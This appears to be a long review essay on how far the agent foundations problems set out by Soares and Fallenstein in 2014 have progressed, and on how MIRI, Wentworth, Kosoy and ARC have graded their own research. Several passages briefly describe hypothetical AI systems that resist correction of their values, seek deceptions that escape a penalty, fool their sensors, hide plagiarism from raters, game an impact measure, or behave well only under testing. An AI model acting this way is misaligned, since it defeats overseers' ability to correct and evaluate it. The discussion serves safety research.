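The first problem on the 2014 list is naturalized induction. Soares and Fallenstein asked what task a learner faces when it is part of its world, which possible worlds contain it, how to weight those worlds by simplicity, and how to score the learner. The best answer so far came from work on a problem in game theory.

Suppose two players repeat the same game forever. Each starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the strategies the other might be using, and updates it after every round, always playing the best reply to its current beliefs. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that such players end up close to a Nash equilibrium, where neither could gain much by changing strategy. Their proof requires each player's prior to contain a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives positive probability to the strategy the other is actually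 using.

The condition is hard to meet, because the other player's strategy is itself a best reply to a prior. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best replies to beliefs about that set. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy in the set cooperates until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. The best reply to any mixture of these is to cooperate until the other player seems about to defect and then defect first, which is also in the set. But if we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, the set no longer contains every best reply. A player who has defected first might now do best to go back to cooperating, in case the opponent is playing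 tit-for-tat, and no strategy in the set does that.

With large sets of strategies, working out the best reply usually takes more computing power than any strategy in the set has. Hutter's ideal agent AIXI considers every computable world but isn't computable, so it can't consider a world that contains another AIXI.

In 2015 Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way round this. They imagined programs that can flip coins and consult an oracle, a device that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?" The programs in the questions can consult the same oracle, which allows a version of the liar paradox. A program could ask whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, and then do the opposite of what the oracle says. If the oracle always says yes, the program always outputs 0, and if it always says no, the program always outputs 1, so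 either answer is wrong.

A *reflective oracle* avoids the paradox because it may answer at random when the true probability is exactly p. Here it answers yes half the time, so the program outputs 1 exactly half the time and either answer is allowed. If a program might run forever without an output, the oracle can assign the missing probability to either output. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano used a fixed-point theorem to prove that such an oracle exists, much as Garrabrant's group later used one to set the prices in a logical inductor. Later in 2015, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor used reflective oracles to build versions of Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI whose hypotheses include worlds containing reasoners as powerful as themselves.

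In 2016, Leike and colleagues brought the construction closer to real computers by proving that some reflective oracle is *limit-computable*. This means a computer can produce a series of guesses that approach the oracle's answers, although nobody can tell how close the current guess is. Their procedure starts with rough answers to the first few questions and tests them by running the programs for a few steps. It then adds questions, precision and steps, and backtracks whenever the answers contradict what the programs do. Because a reflective oracle exists, there is some line of guesses that the procedure never has to abandon.

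Leike and colleagues then considered players who don't know what game they are in. Always playing the best reply can fail here, because a player who wrongly believes that some action is ruinous will never try it, and so never correct the belief. They used *Thompson sampling* instead. The player picks one hypothesis at random, weighted by how strongly it believes each, acts on that hypothesis for a while and then picks again. If everyone does this, the probability that each player's strategy is close to a best reply approaches 1.

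However, this wasn't quite what Kalai and Lehrer had asked for, since their players know the game and always play best replies. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the 2016 paper "did not fully correctly formulate or prove" a solution to the original problem. Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor worked on both papers.

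The new proof covers every strategy that a program can carry out with the help of a given reflective oracle, including all computable strategies. The set also includes a strategy, ζ, that imitates a mixture of all the others. For each strategy π in the set, there is a constant c > 0 such that ζ gives every sequence of moves at least c times the probability that π gives it. A player who expects opponents to play ζ therefore doesn't rule out any moves they might actually make. The best reply to ζ is also in the set, so Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to any repeated game with computable payoffs.

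In matching pennies, for example, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. An opponent can beat a player who is predictable. Players who care little about the future end up showing each side about half the time, even though Bayesian reasoning never requires anyone to randomize.

Earlier impossibility theorems seemed to rule this out. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that if you change the payoffs by small random amounts, the two sides of the coin are almost never worth exactly the same to a player. Players then stop randomizing, and either fail to predict each other or miss a chance to exploit what they predict. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this result because their payoffs can't be arbitrary real numbers, and because the oracle influences the players' beliefs enough to make the two sides exactly equal in value. So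 the randomness in the players' behaviour comes partly from the oracle.

John Nachbar had proved that no set of strategies can have four desirable properties together. The set in the 2025 paper lacks one of them, roughly that every randomizing strategy has a deterministic counterpart that only makes moves the randomizing strategy was reasonably likely to make. Wyeth and colleagues give a strategy with no such counterpart. In round t it does the opposite of what program t on the list would do, so every deterministic program on the list differs from it in at least one round.

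The weakest assumption is that all the players use the same oracle. Many reflective oracles exist, and they can answer the borderline questions differently. Wyeth and colleagues find it "hard to see" how to justify the assumption, though they suggest it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

This is some of the best evidence of progress in agent foundations, because people outside the field posed the problem. Economists had worked on it since 1993 and had found large obstacles but only small examples. It isn't among MIRI's fifteen problems, so someone who judged progress only by that list would miss it. The gap in the 2016 proof reflects less well on the field. A correction took nine years to appear, possibly because few people had read the proof closely.

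In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), a team mostly at Google, build on reflective oracles, which they call a "landmark mathematical construction". They use the oracles for agents that predict their own actions along with everything else, and they prove a version of the grain of truth result in which each agent's hypotheses include the agent itself. Without reflective oracles, they would have no broad class of agents that meets the conditions of their theorems. Hutter is also an author of this paper, so the two groups overlap.

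### What remains of the problem of realistic worlds

A simpler way to make AIXI part of its world is to let it treat its own actions as more data to predict. Researchers had assumed that this fails. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved that it can fail, using a world where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. For some sequences of actions, the predictor never reliably learns this rule. However, an adversary has to choose the actions, and the agent might never choose such a sequence itself. Rescaling the predictor's probabilities to add up to 1 also lets it learn any deterministic world.

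Naturalized induction is partly solved. Wyeth and Hutter consider the version of AIXI with a reflective oracle an "excellent (and perhaps underappreciated)" approach. Its main fault, in their view, is its unlimited computing power, which makes it unclear what the theory implies about an agent that improves itself. The agent also still receives its reward as part of what it observes, whereas Soares and Fallenstein wanted to score agents by what happens in the world.

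The second problem, ontology identification, is how to find the objects of a goal inside a model of the world. Taylor and colleagues restated it in 2016 as a problem about learning goals. Suppose someone wants a system to put a sandwich in a room, and the system can fool its camera with a photograph of one. Taylor and colleagues suggested that the system learn a short summary of each situation, chosen to predict what it would see after various further actions. A photograph and a sandwich look different once the camera moves, so their summaries should differ. The system would then aim for a situation whose summary is close to that of a real sandwich.

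This fails if the system plugs its sensors into a virtual reality where everything it could ever see is consistent with there being a sandwich. Taylor and colleagues thought it might help to let the summary change only slowly. Just before the system enters the virtual reality, it can still back out and see that there is no sandwich, and one step later its summary would have to be nearly the same as before. They left it to others to formalize this idea.

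### Counterfactuals

Soares and Fallenstein posed two problems about decisions. The first is to find a procedure that always identifies the best action available to a given agent. The second, which still has no agreed solution, is to determine what would follow for other programs if a deterministic program made a choice it doesn't in fact make. If a program defects, then "this program cooperates" is a false statement of mathematics, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a false statement. A theory of counterfactuals would have to specify which facts change along with the choice and which stay fixed. An exact copy's choice should presumably change too, but it is less clear what happens to the choice of an imperfect copy or one written in another programming language. Functional decision theory, which MIRI's researchers developed later, relies on such counterfactuals without defining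 them in general.

Meulemans and colleagues avoid the question by using evidential reasoning. Their agent chooses the action that would be the best news about the world, so it needs only the probability of each outcome given each action. In a prisoner's dilemma against its copy, the agent expects the copy to do what it does, so it cooperates. The same reasoning handles imperfect copies, because the agent treats similarity as a correlation that it believes in to some degree. Its designers don't have to build in this belief. A world with two similar agents takes less code to describe than a world with two unrelated ones, so a prior that favours simple worlds already correlates the agent's actions with those of similar agents.

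But the old difficulty returns for actions the agent never takes. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy, there are beliefs under which an agent should stick to it, because it would take any departure as a sign that it lives in a bad world. Since the agent never departs, it never learns otherwise, and its beliefs about what would happen if it acted differently can be almost arbitrary. Evidential reasoning also still has trouble with the medical version of Newcomb's problem.

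### Logical uncertainty and trust in successors

The agenda divided logical uncertainty into two questions. The first was how a reasoner with limited deductive ability can approximate a consistent set of probabilities for all logical statements. Soares and Fallenstein suggested considering any assignment of true and false that looks consistent so far and discarding it when a contradiction appears. Logical inductors do something very similar, so this question has an answer, though not a practical one.

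The second problem was to find a "satisfactory" prior over logical statements that a bounded reasoner can approximate. Soares and Fallenstein admitted that it wasn't clear which properties were desirable, or even possible. Logical induction settled much of that, but it still can't be directed at the questions that matter for a decision, so the problem is only partly solved.

For Vingean reflection, MIRI listed the obstacle from Löb's theorem as a separate problem and warned that giving up proofs might not help, because similar obstacles had turned up in early probabilistic logics. The self-trust theorem for logical inductors and later work by Demski and colleagues showed that giving up proofs did help.

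Reflective oracles also help somewhat here, because they let an agent find out how an equally powerful agent is likely to behave by asking a series of questions about the other agent's program, without running it. But the successor in MIRI's problem is supposed to be smarter than its builder, and there is still no theory that covers a smarter successor of a different design.

### Correction and values

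Soares and Fallenstein asked what sort of reasoning would reflect that an agent may be flawed in dangerous ways, and they rejected two easy answers. An agent uncertain about its values will still resist changes to how it learns them, even if that method is faulty. An agent penalized for deception has a reason to look for deceptions the penalty doesn't cover. Taylor and colleagues made a similar point about approaches like the off-switch game. If such a system became wrongly certain that people value only the sensation of pleasure, it might gather resources to put as many people as possible on opiates. The 2025 proofs about agents with a few built-in safety values cover more, but they depend on reasonably vigilant overseers.

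The narrower problem of utility indifference was to find a suitable utility function. Thornley proposed giving the agent incomplete preferences, which would leave it with no single utility function to maximize. His proposal replaced the original problem, perhaps with a better one.

On values, one problem in the agenda was how to model a system's operators and extract their preferences from the model. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that inferring preferences from behaviour requires assumptions about how people err. Soares and Fallenstein treated the last problem on the list, how to act when uncertain about morality, as mostly a matter for philosophers.

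### The machine-learning agenda

MIRI presented the second agenda as a new project in a 2016 talk by Taylor, which it published as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017). Machine-learning researchers were already working on much of it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei and colleagues published in 2016, includes close counterparts to four of MIRI's eight topics: ambiguity identification, informed oversight, environmental goals and impact measures.

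Ambiguity identification had the longest history. Taylor and colleagues illustrate it with an old parable about a network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. In the training pictures, all the Soviet tanks were in sunshine and all the American ones were under cloud, so the network learned to recognize the weather. A method called KWIK ("knows what it knows"), published in 2008, keeps every hypothesis that fits the data and answers only when they all agree. Given a picture of an American tank in sunshine, it would ask a person, because the tank hypothesis and the weather hypothesis give different answers. Its guarantees hold only if one of the hypotheses is correct, and in 2016 efficient versions existed only for simple kinds of hypothesis.

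Developers now routinely train language models to imitate human writing and then to earn people's approval, using ratings of their answers. Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees that these methods don't provide, such as that the system makes "zero significant mistakes" after a certain period. Informed oversight was meant to address one reason ratings can mislead. A system that writes novels might plagiarize, and a reader can find plagiarism much harder to detect than it was to commit, even if the reader is more intelligent than the system. Christiano had suggested training the system to produce a report with each novel, listing the works it drew on. Nobody knew what such a report should contain in general, since it would also have to reveal kinds of cheating that no one had thought of.

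The simplest impact measure compares the world after a system acts with how the world would have been if the system had done nothing. If the task is to build a house for a family, the family living there also counts as a difference. The system could lower its measured impact by building the house and keeping the family out. A related worry led to the idea of conservative concepts. A system that has seen 10,000 screwdrivers and is asked to make one might make a tiny one, because it is cheaper to make and still passes the system's test for a screwdriver. Machine-learning researchers already knew that classifiers accept strange examples like this.

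MIRI contributed more to mild optimization. Nick Bostrom had suggested systems that stop at a good enough plan. But if such a system is told to make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with 99.9% certainty, the first plan it finds might be to make as many as physically possible, which is also good enough. Taylor's alternative, the *quantilizer*, starts from an ordinary distribution of actions and picks at random from the best 1%. Its expected harm is at most a hundred times that of an action picked at random from the whole distribution. The hard part is finding a distribution whose typical actions are very safe but whose best 1% can accomplish the task.

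The agenda contains little evidence that machine learning got these topics from MIRI. Taylor and colleagues cite work by others on nearly all of them, some from as early as 2000. They also thank Christiano for "seeding many of the initial ideas", especially for informed oversight and human imitation. Christiano co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and had worked with MIRI's researchers on reflective oracles, so the two agendas partly had a common source. MIRI has a better claim to priority on ambiguity identification and low impact, which were on its list in 2014, but it drew on earlier research there too. Imitation and training on ratings would almost certainly have become common without MIRI.

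### The status of each problem

| Problem | Main result or approach | What remains | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalized induction | Reflective oracles (2015), grain of truth proof (2025) | Limited computing power, goals beyond reward | Partly solved |
| Ontology identification; environmental goals (2016) | Summaries that predict later observations | Ruling out perfect illusions | Reformulated |
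| Theory of counterfactuals | Evidential agents that predict themselves (2025) | Beliefs about actions never taken | Reformulated |
| Logical counterfactuals | Cooperation between programs that read each other's code (2014) | What a different choice implies for other programs | Unsolved |
| Impossible possibilities | Logical induction (2016) | Speed | Solved in principle |
| Logical priors | Logical induction (2016) | Speed, focus on useful questions | Partly solved |
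| Vingean reflection | Self-trust (2016), *Understanding Trust* (2025) | Smarter successors of another design | Partly solved |
| Löbian obstacle | Probabilistic reasoning in place of proofs | Very high confidence in a successor | Reformulated |
| Corrigibility; averting instrumental incentives (2016) | Off-switch game (2017), built-in safety values (2025) | Agents that are confidently wrong | Partly solved |
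| Utility indifference | Incomplete preferences (2024) | Whether capable agents would keep them | Reformulated |
| Domesticity; impact measures (2016) | Comparison with doing nothing | Separating side effects from intended ones | Taken over by machine learning |
| Multi-level world-models | Representations learned by neural networks | Finding a goal's objects in them | Taken over by machine learning |
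| Ambiguity identification (both lists) | Methods that ask when hypotheses disagree | Complex hypotheses, none exactly right | Taken over by machine learning |
| Operator modelling | Proof that behaviour is not enough (2017) | Which assumptions to make about human error | Reformulated |
| Normative uncertainty | Work in moral philosophy | An agreed theory | Left to philosophers |
| Robust human imitation (2016) | Training on human writing | Guarantees | Taken over by machine learning |
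| Informed oversight (2016) | Training on human ratings | Faults that raters can't see | Taken over by machine learning |
| Conservative concepts (2016) | Research on misleading examples | A definition of "conservative" | Taken over by machine learning |
| Mild optimization (2016) | Quantilizers (2015) | A safe starting distribution | Unsolved |

The AI systems that proved hundreds of theorems in autumn 2026 worked on questions that someone had already stated precisely. Few problems in the table are stated that precisely. Utility indifference comes closest, because the question is whether a certain kind of function exists. Work on reflective oracles has produced questions better suited to these systems. For example, Wyeth and colleagues ask which probability distributions a program can sample from no matter which reflective oracle it uses. An AI system could answer that without anyone first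 agreeing on what an agent is.

Soares and Fallenstein deliberately chose problems that they thought people couldn't safely hand over to AI. They argued that it is risky to delegate a crucial task before understanding exactly what the task is. Their argument is a good reason for people to check whether a precise statement is the right one, but little reason to distrust a machine-checked proof of it.

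### Restated and dropped questions

The table is a rough guide at best, and counting its entries would be misleading. The Löbian obstacle is one difficulty within Vingean reflection, and utility indifference is a toy version of corrigibility, so merging each pair would change the proportion of solved problems. Some questions also contain words like "satisfactory", so people can agree on what researchers have proved but disagree about whether an answer is good enough.

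The lists of problems themselves changed. Originally, the first agenda, by Soares and Fallenstein, was titled *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, and its section on values was titled "The Value Learning Problem". According to an update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), the agenda's new title was partly meant to distinguish it from the second agenda. Those changes were harmless, but restating a problem can make it easier. A system that reliably puts sandwiches in rooms would satisfy the 2016 version of ontology identification, even if its designers could not say where the diamonds are in a model written in quantum physics.

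Researchers may also drop a question because it was a bad one, which can be progress. If advanced AI never acts on formal proofs, the Löbian obstacle in its original form may not need a solution, and Demski's loss of interest in it was good judgement. The later agenda no longer lists multi-level world-models as a separate problem, and it is hard to tell whether MIRI's researchers had learned that the question was poorly chosen or just had other things to do.

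## Researchers' grades of their own agendas

MIRI also graded its own work on these problems at the time. For 2015 and 2016 it published its forecasts next to the results, so outsiders can check how well its researchers predicted where their work would succeed. Other researchers have since reported on their own agendas, though some stated their expectations beforehand more clearly than others.

### MIRI's forecasts and grades

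Nate Soares, who began leading MIRI in 2015, forecast progress in five areas on a five-point scale. A 1 meant "limited" progress, 2 "weak-to-modest", 3 "modest", 4 "modest-to-strong" and 5 "sizable". MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) lists the scores together.

| Area | 2015 forecast | 2015 grade | 2016 forecast | 2016 grade | 2017 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
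| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Error tolerance | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Value specification | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In its review of 2015, MIRI (2016) explained its grades by area. It gave logical uncertainty a 5 for reflective oracles and for discovering that the problem could be split in two. It gave decision theory a 3. Andrew Critch had proved that programs with limited computing power can cooperate after reading each other's code, but a conjecture of Garrabrant's about counterfactuals and proof length turned out to be false, as did a revised version. MIRI also gave Vingean reflection a 3, for a machine-checked proof that each system in an endless chain of reasoning systems can trust the next, as long as the systems can't keep passing the same task along forever.

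Error tolerance got a 1 because MIRI's researchers had spent some effort on corrigibility without a breakthrough. MIRI thought corrigibility might be less tractable than it had seemed, or might first need better theories of logical uncertainty. MIRI was still fairly hopeful, and Soares again forecast a 3 for 2016, but the grade was again a 1. MIRI explained that the work was at an early stage and that its researchers had spent much of the year writing up results and proposals. Soares later called this one of the year's main mistakes.

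The two high grades for 2016, a 5 for logical uncertainty and a 4 for Vingean reflection, both came mainly from logical induction, so the ten grades are not independent pieces of evidence.

### What ten pairs of numbers can show

At first the forecasts look well calibrated. The ten forecasts for 2015 and 2016 average 2.8, as do the ten grades, and five forecasts match their grades exactly.

But an average can be right even when the individual forecasts are poor, and seven of the ten forecasts were 3s. The correlation between forecasts and grades is only about 0.35, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. It falls to about 0.02 without the 2016 pair for logical uncertainty, where the forecast and the grade were both 5. If the 2016 pair for Vingean reflection is removed instead, where Soares forecast a 1 and the grade was a 4, the correlation rises to about 0.63. Because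 removing one pair changes it this much, the correlation is weak evidence about anyone's skill at forecasting.

The most important pair is also the most doubtful, because readers had no way to check whether Soares made the forecast before the result existed. He first published his 2016 forecasts that August, in a strategy update where MIRI (2016) also mentioned a "sizable new logical uncertainty result" that it would announce soon, which was logical induction. Soares said he had made the forecasts earlier in the year, and he may well have made this one before the result existed. The 2015 forecasts have a similar problem. Soares described a summary he had jotted down in 2016, comparing the previous year's progress with what he had expected, but it is unclear whether he had written down those expectations in advance. He promised to publish his forecasts early in the year from 2017 onwards.

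Soares's forecasts missed by one point on average, compared with 1.2 points for someone who always forecast a 3. For 2016 alone, his forecasts missed by an average of 1.2 points, while repeating the 2015 grades would have missed by only 0.4. He seems to have based that year's forecasts partly on where MIRI planned to put its effort. He expected little from Vingean reflection because MIRI had made it a low priority, and more from error tolerance and value specification because the new machine-learning agenda was about them.

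The averages and correlations are only illustrative. They treat the steps of the scale as equal, which MIRI warned readers against. Three "limited" results don't add up to one "modest" result. Each grade also reflects only the largest result in its area, so a year with ten modest results gets the same 3 as a year with one. The number of exact matches doesn't depend on equal steps, but it still depends on who decided what counted as "modest".

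Nate Soares, who led MIRI, graded its 2015 research progress himself, and the 2016 grades appeared in a review by his second-in-command, Malo Bourgon. Neither had a fixed standard to apply, so readers can use the grades to compare MIRI's results with its hopes, but not to judge how large the results were. Outside reviewers gave a lower estimate of MIRI's progress in the same period.

The low grades are more believable than the high ones. An organization raising money had little reason to invent two years of failure on corrigibility, the topic on its agenda most obviously connected to safety. Soares also appears to have learned from those years, since in 2017 he lowered his forecast for error tolerance to 1.

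Soares recorded the 2017 forecasts on 21 March, and this time MIRI published them with most of the year still ahead. They average 1.6, but they covered only public work. MIRI planned to spend more of the year on research it would keep private, and Soares gave the reduced hours for public research as one reason for expecting less. Low scores for 2017, even if accurate, would therefore have shown little about how hard the problems were.

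### Soares's five-year milestone

Soares also said in a public Q&A in 2015 that he would be thrilled if MIRI made serious progress within five years on any of five open problems: logical uncertainty, identifying the best available decision, naturalized induction, working out what an agent's goals refer to, and Vingean reflection.

At another session a year later (MIRI, 2016), Soares said that logical induction was serious progress on two of the five, "maybe three". Logical uncertainty is clearly one of them, and Vingean reflection is presumably another, because of the self-trust theorem.

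This is better evidence than the yearly grades, because Soares named the problems and the deadline before anyone had the result. Readers can also examine the theorems and judge whether "serious progress" is fair. It is fair for logical uncertainty, but the claim is weaker for Vingean reflection, because the theorem covers only a reasoner's own later beliefs.

The goal was also easy to meet, since it required progress on only one of five problems. Soares described what would please him rather than what he expected, and missing the goal would not have committed him to any conclusion about the agenda.

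In the 2016 session someone asked MIRI's staff what would make them give up on it. Soares said he might if he learned that academia and industry would do the necessary research anyway, or that MIRI's research path was doomed. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a MIRI researcher, said he would probably do something else if MIRI's research was not moving fast enough, steering academia and industry towards safety looked too difficult, and he thought game-changing AI was close. MIRI's leaders later gave much the same reasons for changing course.

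### MIRI's later verdicts

In 2017, senior staff at MIRI concluded that human-level AI might arrive sooner than they had thought, though their combined estimate still gave a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have built it by 2035. MIRI then started new lines of research that it would not publish until at least late that year, partly to avoid speeding up AI development. In November 2018 it announced that it would keep most new results private by default, and in December 2020 it reported that this newer research had largely failed. Outsiders can't check that assessment because they never saw most of the work. The assessment also doesn't cover the public agenda of 2014, from which the newer research had departed.

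In 2022, Rob Bensinger, who handled research communications at MIRI, wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares were no longer focusing on alignment research. He was answering comments on an old strategy document by Yudkowsky, *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022). When a reader asked whether to find the change encouraging or discouraging, Bensinger answered, "Discouraged." He explained that the two felt that "their past alignment research efforts failed" and knew of no new direction promising enough to put their own time into.

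Another reader was surprised because they had thought topics like logical induction were still being researched. Bensinger replied that the research had produced results and some people at MIRI were still working on it, but that Yudkowsky and Soares thought the results were coming too slowly to matter before advanced AI arrived. He added that neither had reviewed his wording.

Read with its explanation, the first remark is a judgement of the research's speed against a deadline that had moved. The same research could have looked adequate to someone who expected advanced AI in 2070. Quoted alone, the remark can easily be mistaken for an admission that agent foundations had got nowhere. The verdict matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to fund this work for safety reasons, but it is weaker evidence of whether the theory advanced.

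MIRI acted on the same judgement in 2024 by putting policy and public communication ahead of research. Its Agent Foundations team left that June. By then, almost nine years after Soares named his five problems, two of them, on decisions and on what goals refer to, had no agreed solution.

### Wentworth's plan

John Wentworth has published a plan for solving alignment, or an update to it, at the end of every year since 2021. His original plan was to clear up basic confusions about agency and then build an AI that learns human values and acts on them. He gave this a better than even chance of working before artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that is generally about as capable as people) killed everyone. He expected to have 10 to 15 years.

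Most of his own work is on *natural abstraction*, the idea that many different minds will arrive at the same concepts because of how the world is structured. His standard example is a box of gas. Collisions between molecules soon make almost everything an observer knew about the gas useless for prediction, except the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. A human, an AI and an alien would all need those quantities to predict the gas's behavior. If human values also depend on concepts of this kind, researchers might be able to find the same concepts inside an AI.

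In 2021 Wentworth explained why he expected to move faster than MIRI had. He argued that MIRI had mostly asked how to build an AI with certain desirable properties, and only secondarily what agents are in general. Nobody trying to understand how a bacterium makes decisions, he reasoned, would start with agents that search for proofs. He therefore took MIRI's slow progress as only weak evidence that the subject was hard. He also said he had found the subject tractable when he aimed directly at a general theory.

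Scott Garrabrant, who was still at MIRI, disagreed. He divided its research into three periods with almost entirely different people, and argued that all of them had been aiming at agency in general. He said they used proof-based agents because those were the ones they could prove things about. He suggested that Wentworth should count MIRI's lack of progress against his own plan at least as much as if MIRI had spent half as long on exactly the research Wentworth planned. He didn't think this was a large adjustment, since MIRI had averaged only about four visible agent foundations researchers over the previous decade. Counting half of their time gives roughly twenty researcher-years of work to weigh against the plan. Wentworth accepted the point.

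Garrabrant supported the plan, so he had no motive to disparage it. His comment is also an unusually direct admission that MIRI's progress had been slow, and it comes from the person who developed logical induction.

In his first update, *The Plan* (2022), Wentworth wrote that the plan was going "Pretty well!" He said he had privately expected it to take eight years, with about three for the core concepts and five for getting the theory to work in practice, with some overlap. He judged that he was on schedule or slightly ahead. He hadn't published the eight-year figure in 2021, so readers had to take his word that it was his original estimate.

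Wentworth had published a nearer goal, though. He had hoped to have efficient algorithms for finding natural abstractions in simulated worlds by the middle of 2022, and this "basically didn't happen". He and another researcher both tried it in the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid, and failed. A more limited version worked quite well in a network that generates images. Wentworth pointed out that when theory advances quickly and practice slowly, the theory may be drifting away from reality, but he thought the gap was still too small to worry about.

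He also made a new forecast, putting a 40% chance on alignment researchers converging within a year or two on decoding the internal language of neural networks. This was part of his broader expectation, from 2021, that the field would settle on shared questions and methods within about five years. He saw early signs of that because he, Garrabrant and Paul Christiano had all ended up working on roughly the same problem.

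By the end of 2023, the first step of Wentworth's plan had become to understand abstraction well enough to read an AI's concepts reliably. The next was to find a suitable goal among those concepts and direct the AI's planning toward it. In *The Plan* (Wentworth, 2023), he hoped for a "grand theorem" showing that certain structures inside a trained system come to match natural abstractions in its environment. His main advance that year was natural latents, a mathematical account of what the parts of a system have in common. Unlike his earlier theory, it could handle approximations. He and his collaborator David Lorell were also trying out the theory on an image generator, and planned to turn any success into a product to get feedback from customers.

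Wentworth and Lorell spent three or four months on an image editor meant to let users change what a person would naturally think of as one thing, such as the position of someone's head, but the product didn't work. At the end of 2024, Wentworth called the project "a pretty major mistake", mainly because it had taught them so little. Several weeks of applying the theory to fluids also produced nothing notable. He had largely given up hope that the field would settle on shared methods, and his probability of a good outcome had fallen below 50%. He thought he and Lorell would have to become three or four times as productive to be on track, which he considered possible. He also said they had achieved far more than he would have expected from two people in 2020.

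The latest update, *The Plan* (Wentworth, 2025), moves the main focus away from natural latents, which Wentworth calls a major foothold and arguably the only rigorous one so far. He and Lorell are now looking for the next foothold, a search he describes as "wide open, very exploratory". They can say which information about a system matters at a distance, but not how best to represent it or what laws it will follow. They understand even less about how trained networks store concepts.

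Wentworth is behind his own timeline. The three years he allowed for the core concepts ended in late 2024, and a year later he was still looking for some of them. The five years he gave the field end in late 2026, and he had abandoned that expectation two years early. So far his record fits Garrabrant's warning better than his own expectation of fairly fast progress.

Readers of Wentworth's 2025 update disagreed about how much he had achieved. One wrote that he didn't seem to be making much progress given how close he had said he was, and accused him of jumping from a few examples to a general theory. This reader admitted they hadn't followed the work in detail since the summer of 2024, and still ranked Wentworth third among thinkers on the philosophy of alignment. A second reader guessed that some 10,000 people in history had done at least as much to explain how concepts work, then allowed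 that the number might be nearer 1,000. These are impressions, but the first reader could at least compare the results with a schedule Wentworth had published.

### Kosoy's agenda and the Alignment Research Center

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda aims at a mathematical theory of agents that learn with limited computing power. She leads a small group called CORAL. Her status report, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023), sets out the problems, the insights so far and the directions she would try next. It also describes *Physicalist Superimitation*, a proposed method for getting an AI to learn its user's values and act on them reliably. The method rests on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents that can't describe their world exactly. Kosoy called the method "hypothesized", so she was not claiming to have shown that it works.

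Kosoy has stated a clear eventual test for her theory. In a funding proposal, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, she says it will "ultimately" let people prove that an alignment method works under well-defined assumptions, and she names Physicalist Superimitation as one candidate. If someone publishes such a proof, others can check it and debate the assumptions without relying on Kosoy's opinion of her own progress. But "ultimately" sets no date, so the lack of a proof in any given year doesn't count as a failure. The proposal sought money to hire a third researcher and raised nothing, which shows how small the effort is but not whether the mathematics is good. Kosoy's list of posts includes two new papers on learning theory from 2025.

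The Alignment Research Center (ARC), founded by Christiano, studies how to estimate what a computation will do by examining its workings, a question close to logical uncertainty. This programme produced the 2022 and 2024 papers on heuristic arguments. Its long-term goal is to estimate how often an AI would do something catastrophic, even if it never does so in testing, and then train the AI to lower that estimate.

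ARC wants estimates that don't assume untested cases resemble tested ones, because a deceptive AI could behave well in every test. Suppose you want to know whether, among the first billion whole numbers, more have an even or an odd number of prime factors. You check 100 of them and find that 60 have an even number and 40 an odd number. A pollster would conclude that "even" leads by about 20 percentage points. The kind of estimator ARC wants would start from the presumption that the two are equally common and that one number's result is no evidence about another's. Its estimate would be that "even" leads by only about 20 numbers out of the billion.

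In a 2026 overview for ARC, one of its researchers, speaking only for himself, assessed each part of the programme. The central conjecture is that, for any type of network, some such estimator does at least as well as sampling on average when the network's internal settings are random. ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling for simple layered networks. Trained networks are not random, so the estimator also needs a description of the structure that training produced. On this part of the work, the researcher admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example, and says that continued failure on simple examples "will be a huge red flag".

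The rest of the programme is less advanced. ARC has recently broken the problem of handling real-world data into definite technical questions, but has spent little time on them. The author says the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what an AI should be aligned to. An older goal, detecting when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons, is mostly on hold. The author can't say how such detection would work, and nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture. Earlier public accounts of ARC's research leave out much of what is now central to it.

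ARC's self-assessment is the most informative of the recent ones, because ARC grades each part separately and gives some very low marks. Its warning about simple examples also describes what failure would look like. But the assessment sets no deadline, and the underlying principle is hard to refute, because when an estimate turns out wrong, ARC expects that a better argument would reveal some structure the estimator had missed. That may be true, but it makes one wrong estimate only weak evidence against the principle. ARC also has no clear definition of "mechanistic", its word for the kind of estimate it allows.

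### Which claims could have failed

Wentworth's goal for the middle of 2022 was the easiest of these claims to test, because it set a date for building algorithms that other people could have run. He acknowledged that he missed it. Nobody can check his estimate of his chance of overall success until advanced AI arrives.

Soares's 2017 forecasts had dates too, and MIRI published them in time, but only MIRI could say what counted as "modest progress". His five-year goal was less precise about the amount of progress but more useful to outsiders, because it named problems. ARC and Kosoy describe results that would be easier to recognize than "modest progress", such as a working toy example or a proof, but they don't say when to expect them.

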